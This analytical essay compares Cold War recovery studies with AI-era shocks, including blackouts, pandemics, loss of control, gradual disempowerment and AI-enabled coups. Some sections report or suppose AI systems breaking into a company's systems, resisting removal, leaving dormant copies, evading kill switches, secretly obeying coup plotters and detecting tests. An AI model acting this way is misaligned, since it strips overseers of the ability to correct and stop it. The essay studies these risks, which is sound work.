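Rodriguez expected many institutions and values to survive because some have lasted for millennia, but slavery and hereditary rule also lasted for millennia. MacAskill argued elsewhere in his book that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he was right, survivors could regain engines and electricity and still practise slavery, and his optimism about recovery applies only to industry.

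Only one group has to survive for the species to continue, and only one region has to industrialise for industry to return. But the first region to industrialise could conquer the others or impose its values on them, so the worth of the resulting civilisation may depend on which region that is. Having many groups of survivors gives much less protection against this than against extinction or the permanent loss of industry. The new civilisation could also be better than today's, for instance if people remembered the disaster and handled dangerous technology more carefully. Nobody has found a good way to estimate how likely either outcome is.

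Two chapters of *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection on past and possible future collapses, bear on this question. Haydn Belfield's chapter connects collapse and recovery with existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. A collapse could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it, because they might fail to rebuild or build something much worse.

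In the other, Luke Kemp argues that inequality and extractive hierarchy make societies fragile. If so, people who rebuilt the old hierarchy would also rebuild a cause of the next collapse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse over 5,000 years, Kemp found that many ordinary people were better off after their rulers fell. They could often return to farming or move away. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse because most people depend on global systems and no longer know how to feed themselves, and because states have nuclear weapons. His work weakens the common assumptions that collapse always leaves survivors worse off and that past recoveries are a guide to the next one.

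### How the arguments differ from the Cold War ones

The two sets of forecasts use different deadlines. In Winter's account, the United States had to restart production within months, while in Rodriguez's calculation a recovery that took 33,000 years would count as a success. Hanson thought it mattered little "on a cosmic scale" whether recovery took a thousand years or a hundred thousand. The United States could therefore have failed to restart production in time, and most of its people could have died, without contradicting anything Ord or MacAskill wrote about humanity.

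Like Cold War forecasters, Rodriguez considered food, radiation, conflict and natural shocks separately, and she judged each unlikely to cause extinction. She made a rough allowance for their combined effects, estimating that the extra obstacles in her worst case raised the chance of extinction by only 10 to 20 per cent over her middle case. One commenter thought she had underestimated conflict, because survivors might regain the ability to use weapons of mass destruction before they regained treaties or stable governments.

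MacAskill's use of Hiroshima also has the same problem as Hirshleifer's argument, because the city had a functioning country around it. The independent origins of farming and cities are better evidence, because the people who developed them had no industrial society to help. But they took thousands of years and had untouched supplies of fuel and ores.

Rodriguez clearly improved on the forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s by including nuclear winter and using explicit numbers. A reader can change her factor for institutions and see how much the answer changes. Greene and colleagues' finding could not be tested this way. Rodriguez's numbers still rest on little research. She reported spending five to ten hours on whether people could survive without food, water and power systems, one or two hours on conflict, and about an hour on natural shocks. MacAskill advised her on the project and drew on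 it for his book, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

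## AI-caused shocks that end and leave people in control

Some AI catastrophes would resemble a nuclear attack in that the harm would stop and people could start to rebuild. For example, an AI system might bring down a power grid, through an error or in a cyberattack, or help someone cause a pandemic. If people still controlled the surviving AI systems afterwards, recovery would depend on much the same things as in the Cold War studies, including stockpiles, equipment, workers, institutions and outside help.

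### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 RAND, which had published Winter's model, released *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team asked whether AI could wipe out humanity if it tried, and left aside whether it would try. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate), according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team reasoned through scenarios and did not run a wargame, despite that headline.

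They concluded that even a war using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely spread. They took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, as in Rodriguez's worst case, and isolated communities would be the main obstacle to killing the rest. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. Deliberately heating the planet might, but only through a huge industrial effort that nobody noticed or stopped. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the finding as that killing everyone would be possible but extremely difficult.

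According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without people. Causing considerable devastation would take much less. The Sociable reports that the study found an AI could do it with that goal, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

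The study supports the claim that the species would probably survive, but provides little evidence about whether industry would return. The team looked only for complete extinction, so they would not have counted a worldwide collapse that left a million people alive.

### What a recovery estimate would need

An estimate for a particular shock would need at least five quantities.

| Quantity | Long failure of power, payments or communications | Severe pandemic |
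|---|---|---|
| Days of stocks | Food, water, medicine, cash, batteries and generator fuel | Food, medicine and protective equipment |
| Time to replace scarce equipment | Hours if machines only need restarting, years if large transformers need replacing | Little to replace, but months to develop and make a vaccine |
| Share of key workers lost | Almost none at first | Possibly large, through death, illness, caring for relatives or fear |
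| Regions left unharmed | Neighbours whose grids disconnected in time | Places that kept the disease out |
| State of institutions | Staff are alive but may be unable to pay, communicate or read records | Records survive, but the people who use them may not |

Researchers have measured some of these quantities in recent emergencies, but all of those emergencies were small compared with a nuclear attack.

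### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes this to many interacting faults, mostly in voltage control. AI was not among them. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how three groups of Spanish generators producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds. Spain then lost its links to France and Morocco. Digital Substation puts Spain's total loss at 25,638 megawatts, so the first faults involved only about 8 per cent of the national load. Automatic defences disconnected customers as designed, but could not stop a failure caused by excessive voltage.

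Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) describes the usual method. Operators divide the grid into islands, each with one station that can start without outside power, often a hydroelectric plant. That station starts the others, and operators reconnect customers a few at a time before joining the islands. Reconnecting customers too quickly can damage equipment or set off automatic disconnections that undo the restoration.

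Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the blackout began. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some stations that should have started by themselves did not. But the two countries also had help from power lines to France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* from ACER, the European energy regulators' agency.

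The Iberian blackout affected 60 million people and stopped all trains (Pastucha, 2025, *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*). Electronic payments stopped too. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, reports in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* that some cash machines ran out of notes, while others had notes but no power or network connection. Spain's mortality monitoring suggested 147 more deaths than expected over three days, though the margin of error included zero.

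Spending recovered almost at once. CaixaBank Research found that Spanish households spent 34 per cent less than usual on the day of the blackout. But Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025), in *28A*, found that card spending was 14 per cent above normal the next day and 37 per cent above normal the day after. CaixaBank put the cost at nearly €400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025), or less than 0.1 per cent of GDP.

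Much of this rebound was spending that people had postponed. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant found the same after a blackout in Chile, which reduced economic activity by $70 million on the day, though the loss shrank to $36 million after some of the activity was made up. Supermarkets lost 25 per cent of their sales and recovered less than half of that. People can't postpone a week of meals the way they can postpone buying a coat. We can therefore learn little from the rebound about an outage that outlasts household food supplies.

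### When equipment needs replacing

The Iberian grid came back quickly partly because most generators had only disconnected and needed restarting. Recovery takes longer when equipment is damaged. Tropical Storm Isaias caused more than 3.6 million outages in the north-eastern United States in August 2020. According to *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), recovery was slower after Isaias than after a 2024 blackout in Texas, probably because of wind damage, even though outages peaked higher in Texas.

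The same study shows that input-output models can still undervalue cheap but essential inputs, a problem Block and colleagues found in the 1970s. One of the study's methods treats the loss of 281 million customer-hours of power as a $51.1 million fall in demand for electricity, or about 18 cents per customer-hour. That is roughly what a household would have paid for the power, but far less than the power was worth to someone with a freezer full of food.

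Most longer outages have only been modelled. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025) models a solar storm that cuts off power in New Zealand. In its scenario, power returns to the main cities by the fifth day and to nearly everyone by the sixth. This timetable is an input to the model, much as Dresch and Baum assumed that new capital would arrive after two years. The study can therefore estimate the cost of a six-day outage, but it cannot show that power would be restored that quickly.

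Six days is twice as long as many households may be ready for. De Backer (2026) recalls in *Resilience without limits* that the European Commission asked people in March 2025 to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. The Iberian blackout lasted less than a quarter of that time. Replacing large transformers, which change the voltage of power on the grid, takes far longer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2024 that delivery took between 80 and 210 weeks.

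Quick repairs after small shocks can be a poor guide to how long recovery from a large one would take. Suppose a country keeps 20 spare transformers and can buy 40 more a year. If it loses 15, it can replace them all from stock. If it loses 100, it must wait two years for the last replacement. Nobody could have predicted that delay from the country's record of quick repairs, because no earlier loss had used up the spares.

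Neighbouring countries can help restart a grid only if they still have power themselves, as France did when Spain's grid went down in the Iberian blackout. Grid operators also need telephones to coordinate a restart, and telephone networks need power. After the blackout, a leader of the investigation recommended guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That would help only at the start of an outage lasting several weeks.

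### The repair of PHP

The October 2026 repair of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, is a closer example of a danger involving AI. Researchers using AI found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server, and many people feared a wave of attacks before website owners could install the fixes.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) shows that fixing one security flaw took longer than the emergency response alone suggests. A developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because each option might break other software or create new weaknesses. Work stalled repeatedly, which the foundation calls "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported how serious the flaw was.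 The foundation then had several people work on it full time, and they released the fix 71 days later.

Details leaked on 20 October, so the team released the update a day early. One developer published the code at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), and several European governments took servers offline. Many operators spent the day checking whether they used PHP and whether the update had worked, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes.

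Some attacks had occurred by late October, but there had been no mass attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the secrecy that let large web hosts install the fix early, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In November, PHP's developers had to fix seven more critical flaws, partly because an October repair was incomplete, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the alarm had been an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because there would be little damage whether the repair had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

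The PHP case is better evidence about prevention than about recovery, since the team finished the fix before most websites were harmed. The developers had power, working computers, salaries and ten weeks' notice. Even so, the outcome depended on a few tired people, who would have found it much harder to fix PHP if the attacks had already cut off their communications.

### A severe pandemic

A pandemic would leave factories, power stations and farms standing, so each survivor would have more to work with, as survivors did after the Black Death. But modern industry relies on small groups of specialists, whom Winter's model could not represent.

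COVID-19, the best-measured recent case, killed about 0.2 per cent of the world's population in its first two years. The World Health Organization estimated that between 80,000 and 180,000 of about 135 million health and care workers had died by May 2021. Absences were a much larger problem than deaths. In early January 2022, a US Census Bureau survey suggested that nearly 9 million Americans, equal to about 6 per cent of the number employed, were off work because they had COVID symptoms or were caring for someone who did.

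National averages like these can hide failures in small teams. Suppose a power company's control room has ten qualified operators and needs at least six to stay open. If each operator has a 20 per cent chance of being absent, independently of the others, the room has about a 3 per cent chance of closing. If the chance of absence doubles to 40 per cent, the chance of closure rises to 37 per cent. In a country with 50 such rooms, about two would close on average in the first case and 18 in the second. Colleagues also infect one another, so absences would be more clustered than this calculation assumes.

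Nobody knows how many people would stay away from work in a pandemic that killed a tenth or a third of those it infected. COVID-19 was too mild to test Nordlie's prediction that people would put their families before their jobs, because most key workers could reasonably believe they would survive going to work. If power plant workers stopped believing that, protective equipment and safe housing near the plant might do more to keep the power on than spare parts would.

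The time needed to make a vaccine is somewhat better known. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Eleven months was very fast by earlier standards, but laboratories, factories and regulators were working almost normally. A deadlier disease would make a vaccine more urgent, but it could also delay the vaccine by keeping the people who make it at home.

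Outside help would probably be scarcer in a pandemic than after a blackout. A grid can disconnect from its neighbours in seconds, as France's did from Spain's, but an infection can spread for weeks before anyone notices. A few islands, such as New Zealand, kept COVID-19 mostly out for more than a year. They could preserve skills and institutions through a worse pandemic, but they would be small compared with the countries needing help, as Australia's farms would be in a nuclear winter.

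For a pandemic that killed 40 per cent of people, like the Black Death, an analyst would have to extrapolate from a recent case with a death rate 200 times lower. The analyst could count the stocks and machines, but would have the least evidence about the two quantities that matter most, the share of key workers who keep working and the state of institutions.

### Resilience as a defence

These uncertainties are one reason to prepare for shocks in general instead of predicting a particular one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want to make it central, alongside a broad set of other defences that includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

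They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available. If it does, making the best-known models safe and keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands will not prevent every harm, and society needs to be able to absorb the rest. They also think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. That would give institutions some time to adapt, although they think many need serious reform. The idea builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

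Resilience is especially valuable because people can build it without knowing what will cause a shock. A battery at a telephone mast helps after a storm, a voltage fault or an AI-assisted attack. Spain's automatic defences could not cope with excessive voltage, which shows the weakness of preparing for only one kind of failure. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

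The PHP case gives some support to both sides of the argument. Paid staff and good relations with web hosts made the repair possible, as an advocate of resilience would hope. But the team had known about part of the problem for two years, and acted urgently only when outsiders using AI showed how dangerous it was. If AI finds weaknesses faster than organisations can agree on repairs, slow institutions create danger as well as delaying change.

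A more basic objection is that resilience is useless if everyone dies. One expert who answered a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center thought human extinction could be more likely than not and called other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is a good argument for spending on prevention, especially for anyone who shares that estimate. But stocks and spare parts would still save lives in every outcome short of extinction. They might also make extinction less likely. RAND's team thought isolated communities would be the main obstacle to a pandemic that killed everyone, and supplies would help such communities last longer. The objection is stronger when the cause persists, because people may then have no safe period in which to rebuild.

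De Backer also argues that talk of resilience lets a society accept future losses without naming them. Cold War analysts had the same difficulty with "recovery". A plan that promises a resilient power supply is hard to judge, but one that promises water for 30 days without the grid can be tested by switching off the grid in one town. The more specific plan also makes clear that water is not guaranteed after 30 days.

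Officials may also wrongly treat preparation as permission to take more risk, for example by connecting an unreliable AI system to a power grid because batteries and food stocks are available.

### AI as a helper that may also have failed

AI could make rebuilding much faster. After a pandemic, it might guide less experienced workers through jobs that specialists used to do, which would ease the skill shortages that the Cold War models ignored. The PHP Foundation already uses AI to search for software flaws and check reports of them, although a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

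But AI needs much of what a shock would destroy. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that power grids and communications networks increasingly rely on AI, which itself relies on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. If a grid needed AI to restart, and that AI ran on power from the same grid, the grid might stay down unless the data centre had its own power supply.

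AI can also become unavailable while the power is on. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Within hours the company had switched them off for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. After an AI-caused disaster, a government might well order a much wider shutdown, and might be right to keep it in place until engineers understood what had gone wrong. A company could less easily switch off copies of a model on local computers, but people might not trust those copies either if they shared the fault.

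Suppose a water company's engineers can repair its control system in ten days without AI and four days with it. The company therefore lets some of them go, and a repair without AI then takes 30 days. Relying on AI now shortens the average repair only if AI is unavailable in fewer than 23 per cent of emergencies. Even a service that fails on just one ordinary day in a thousand might be unavailable in almost every emergency that AI had caused or that had cut off the data centres, so its ordinary failure rate doesn't show whether relying on it saves time.

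The company could still use AI for everyday work if it kept enough engineers who could work without it. Regular practice at working by hand, which Lambert had recommended for power stations, would reduce the savings from AI but could keep repair time without AI much closer to ten days than to 30.

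## AI catastrophes whose cause persists

Recovery studies usually start after the attack is over, with the survivors in control of whatever is left. Few analysts stated this assumption. Congressional analysts acknowledged in 1979 that attacks might continue, but they still assumed that the survivors would decide how to use the remaining food and factories.

The chance of recovery, r, can be split into two parts:

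r = q × s

Here q is the chance that people stop the cause and regain control of what they need, and s is the chance that they rebuild after that. Cold War analysts in effect set q at 1 and tried to estimate s. If people have a 50 per cent chance of regaining control and then a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding, the chance of recovery, r, is about 48 per cent. An analyst who estimated s perfectly but ignored q would put it at 95 per cent, twice its true value.

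Some AI catastrophes could make q much lower than 1. People might lose control of AI systems, gradually lose influence to them, or live under a small group that used AI to seize power.

### Losing control of AI systems

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. Published definitions differ on whether people could reverse it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several. The European Union's code of practice covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, could include a model that cheats on a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio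 and colleagues, 2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so its definition includes both catastrophes that people could recover from and catastrophes that they could not.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats those two cases separately. Where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, he proposes that authorities first contain the AI system by cutting off infrastructure it needs, such as data centres, networks or power, then remove the threat, and only then restore what they shut down. If they restored it too early, they could lose control again, because the system might have left dormant copies on other devices.

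This changes the race between rebuilding and running out of food. Survivors of a nuclear attack would want to restart their power stations as soon as they could, but survivors of a loss of control might not dare to switch on even undamaged ones. In the worked example of Winter's race, the country needed 3.6 months of stocks. If it first had to spend four months producing nothing, it would need at least 7.6 months of stocks.

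Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power. He thinks these preparations would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they would expect people to survive it, and make an AI system considering a takeover less sure of success. Kahn made a similar argument about civil defence and deterrence. The preparations would also help if a false alarm led to a shutdown, which could kill many people for no benefit. False alarms are a serious difficulty for the plan, and Gruetzemacher left detecting and verifying a loss of control outside his framework.

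In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people stopped them. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, announced an assessment of the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable either.

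The incident also made part of an earlier judgement out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues had reported that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and that researchers had seen the relevant abilities mainly in laboratories. By September, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The incident is good evidence that the danger extends beyond laboratory tests, but weaker evidence about q, because people regained control quickly and the next system may be harder to stop.

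People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the example of a rocket launch on a cold morning. The people in charge had the right goal, but a rubber seal could not withstand the cold. Many AI agents acting faster than people can follow might cause a similar failure in a market or a power grid. Gruetzemacher calls such cases accidental and expects them to stop once someone breaks the links between the systems. An AI system trying to keep control would adapt to each countermeasure, so q would probably be lower.

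### Measuring severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues tried to place published accounts of loss of control on a common scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They classed eight of these as "bounded" loss of control, where the harm was severe but people could contain it, perhaps at great cost, and the other four as "strict" loss of control, which ended in human extinction.

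In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing work at hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. An analyst could study the aftermath using much the same methods as for a long blackout, but would need to add the time it takes to regain control.

The scale's two axes are severity, which is how many people the event harms and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it would be to stop the harm. The scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic figure for both, and each scenario's two scores are identical. The chart therefore cannot separate a disaster that kills millions and then stops from one that kills nobody and never ends. Stix and colleagues disclose this, and think the two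 measures are close enough for the scenarios they plotted. But the difference between severity and persistence matters most for comparing recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes.

Their idea of persistence also leaves out rebuilding. They compare stopping the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes, without standing the fallen ones back up. In the formula, a persistence score would help estimate q but not s.

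The eight bounded scenarios and four extinctions are a count of what writers have described, not odds of two to one. Extinction may be overrepresented because its harm is unusually easy to calculate. Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside because it was too uncertain for their method. Gruetzemacher notes that people might survive a permanent loss of control but remain marginalised indefinitely. That outcome has no obvious place on a scale that reserves its highest category for extinction.

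### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden event or a hostile AI system. Companies and governments now need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. If AI did more of this work, organisations would need people less and have less reason to serve their interests. A company that kept its human staff might lose business to one that did not, so the change could continue even if many people disliked it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, even without a single transformative advance in AI.

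Most Cold War measures of recovery would not detect such a catastrophe. The factories would still be standing and total output might be higher than before, so GNP would show nothing to recover from. But people would have lost the ability to decide what the economy was for. The attack would also have no end point after which rebuilding could begin.

People might find it harder to take back control the longer they had relied on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI within three months of its introduction. A hospital could probably retrain its staff, but a society that had left most of its skilled work to AI for a generation would have far fewer people able to teach those skills.

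*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges these accounts' assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People who lose their jobs might buy less, strike, or elect governments that restrict AI, and any of these could slow the process. This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but the reaction might come too late, since strikes and elections work best while employers still need workers and governments still depend on voters.

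### A small group that seizes power

In the third case, most people lose control, but someone keeps it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI that is more broadly capable than humans to seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems that appeared to serve the public but secretly obeyed him or her. Exclusive access to the most capable systems would also give a group an advantage no opponent could match.

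These methods could make the resulting regime unusually durable. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary by Forethought's researchers, explains that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. A ruler with an AI army and an AI civil service would not face either kind of refusal.

But a coup in one country would leave other countries free to oppose it. Foreign armies, rather than Germans themselves, overthrew the Nazi government, and West Germany then recovered under foreign occupation. An AI-enabled coup would be permanent only if the group behind it dominated the rest of the world or deterred it indefinitely. Outside help, which mattered so much to bombed cities, could therefore also decide whether a country escaped a dictatorship.

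*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an online post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will catch up. No group would then have exclusive access to such abilities, but fewer people would be needed to cause serious political disruption. Wider access therefore makes permanent domination by one group less likely, but may make attempted coups more common.

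A coup might also lead to a loss of control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily have other people check them. If those systems had aims of their own, the plotters could lose power to them. The two risks are therefore not independent, and adding their probabilities could count some catastrophes twice.

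### Warning, correction and slow diffusion

Many experts think people would correct such problems before they became permanent. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, so early detection would allow people to intervene. Corrective measures become ineffective only at the highest of the five levels on its scale of warning signs.

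Slow adoption, which Kapoor and colleagues expect, could also give people more time. Bengio and colleagues cite US figures that give this some support. Reported use of AI ranged from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. With so little use in those two sectors, food production and rebuilding would depend relatively little on AI. But AI has spread through the United States faster than the internet did at the same stage. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025.

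These replies are most persuasive about a sudden takeover by a system that few organisations have connected to anything important. They are less persuasive about gradual disempowerment, because people would lose influence through the same diffusion that gives them time to react. Stix and colleagues warn that it may be hard to identify when people lose control, especially in advance.

Warnings also help only if people notice them and act. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour in use. If an AI system were gaining resources, people might not be able to delay as long as they did before the PHP repair.

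### Claims that a government cannot cancel

Winter's equation can illustrate how a persisting cause would affect an economy. Electricity, land and machines held by AI systems, or by rulers who would not release them, would act like a larger fixed claim, R. This is only an illustration, since Winter was not writing about AI and nobody knows how large such claims would be.

The undamaged economy in the earlier example has one unit of workers and one unit of capital, and produces one unit of output a year. People need 0.5 units to live on and replacing worn-out machines takes 0.05, which leaves 0.45. If AI systems took 0.5 units a year, people would have just enough to live on but could not replace their machines, so the economy would decline even though it had lost no factories.

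Claims that grow with the economy would do more harm than fixed ones. Suppose only 0.25 units of capital survive and output is 0.5. A fixed claim of 0.15 raises the food stocks the country needs to 5.8 months. A claim of 30 per cent of output starts at the same size but grows as people rebuild, so the country needs about 9 months of stocks. If the AI systems or rulers took everything people tried to invest, capital would never grow and no amount of stored food would be enough.

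After 1945, the Soviet Union dismantled many factories in its zone of Germany and took part of the zone's output as reparations until 1953. The economy still grew, so continuing to take output from an economy can slow its recovery without preventing it. Whether the economy recovers depends on how much the occupying power takes and whether it wants the economy to survive.

AI might also produce far more than it took. If it doubled what people could make with the same machines, the undamaged economy could give up 0.5 units and still have 0.95 left after feeding everyone and replacing its capital. People might then be richer than before but unable to change how anyone used the rest. Winter's equation doesn't measure that loss of freedom, because it tests only whether an economy would be viable.

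### Testing claims of permanence

Claims that a catastrophe would be permanent need the same scrutiny as claims that people would recover. For example, the recent *Sovereign Agents*, from the Washington research organisation CNAS, is subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". The Euronews headline *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) refers to agents that nobody could simply switch off, but remaining out of control forever is much harder than evading a switch. The agents would need electricity and working hardware for as long as they ran. If people still made and repaired the hardware, they would keep some power over the agents.

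A small yearly chance of regaining control can also add up to a large one over time. If people have a 1 per cent chance each year, they have a 63 per cent chance within a century and more than 99.99 per cent within a thousand years. For the loss to be permanent, the yearly chance has to keep falling. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance that people ever regain control is only about 14 per cent.

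Anyone who claims that a catastrophe would be permanent should therefore explain why the chance would fall. It might fall if AI systems kept improving, people forgot how to run things without them, or surveillance made resistance impossible, but it might not if the systems competed with one another or broke down. Stix and colleagues argue that a society that depends on highly capable AI is very likely to face a threat of loss of control eventually, partly because even well-aligned systems can malfunction. By the same reasoning, AI systems that had taken control might malfunction eventually, which could give people an opportunity to take it back.

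Rodriguez's formula took eventual rebuilding for granted, whereas a claim of permanent loss makes the opposite assumption, that people would never regain control however long they survived. Both depend on what happens over thousands of years, for which there is hardly any evidence.

Extinction is the exception, because nobody would be left to recover. The uncertainty there is about how likely extinction is. RAND's team thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, which is a reason to think extinction less likely than a lesser catastrophe.

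### Four kinds of catastrophe compared

The evidence from bombed cities, blackouts and pandemics applies mostly to disasters that end. Loss of control over AI differs most from those disasters in the first two rows of this table.

| | Nuclear war | Infrastructure failure | Severe pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cause stopped? | Analysts usually assume so, but attacks could resume and smoke could linger for years | Usually, once engineers isolate the fault | Only when infections fall, perhaps after a vaccine | No, until people regain control |
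| Who holds the productive assets? | Survivors, though they may dispute ownership | The same owners as before, who may lack power or parts | The same owners as before, who may lack staff | AI systems, the people who direct them, or nobody |
| Stocks | Perhaps months of food, too little for years of failed harvests | Often only days of household supplies | Production can add to them if enough people work | Possibly intact but out of reach, and a shutdown would use them up |
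| Outside help | Plausible after a small war, scarce after a nuclear winter | Good if neighbours still have power | Scarce while the disease is spreading | Possible from unaffected places, none if the loss is worldwide |
| Institutions | Probably badly damaged | Staffed, but perhaps unable to pay or communicate | Intact on paper, but short of staff | May keep working without answering to people |
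| Quality of evidence | Models and smaller disasters, but no full-scale case | Good for short outages, poor for long ones | Good for mild pandemics, poor for very deadly ones | Scenarios, laboratory tests and brief incidents |

Large stocks and undamaged factories are good reasons for optimism in the first three columns. In the last column, they help only if people can use them. A country with a year of food might have time to regain control, but it could also spend that year waiting for a shutdown to end.

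### Comparing the risks

An unrecoverable catastrophe is one after which humanity never regains its former prospects. If a disaster has probability p and people recover from it with probability r, the chance of permanent loss is

p(1 − r)

The table below compares a fairly likely disaster, such as a large war, with a much less likely one whose cause persists. The probabilities are invented.

| Disaster | Probability, p | Chance of recovery, r | Chance of permanent loss |
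|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | 10% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| More likely | 10% | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| More likely | 10% | 0.90 | 1% |
| Less likely, cause persists | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Less likely, cause persists | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.4% |

If people have a 99 per cent chance of recovering from the more likely disaster, the less likely one, which allows no recovery, poses five times as much risk of permanent loss. If the chance is 90 per cent, the more likely disaster poses twice as much risk as the other. A nine-point difference therefore reverses the ranking. The two risks are equal at 95 per cent, which is also MacAskill's quick estimate of the chance of recovery with accessible coal. His estimate without it was 90 per cent.

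Errors in r matter most when r is close to 1. Lowering r from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the risk of permanent loss by ten, while raising it from 0 to 0.2 reduces the risk by only a fifth. A confident claim that civilisation would recover therefore needs much more precise evidence than a claim that it probably would not. None of the evidence from the Cold War or since is good enough to distinguish a 99 per cent chance of recovery from a 90 per cent chance.

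The ranking also depends on p, and experts disagree widely about its value for loss of control. If loss of control had a probability of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, it would rank below the more likely disaster even with r at 0.99. Doubt about recovery is no reason to assume that an AI catastrophe is likely.

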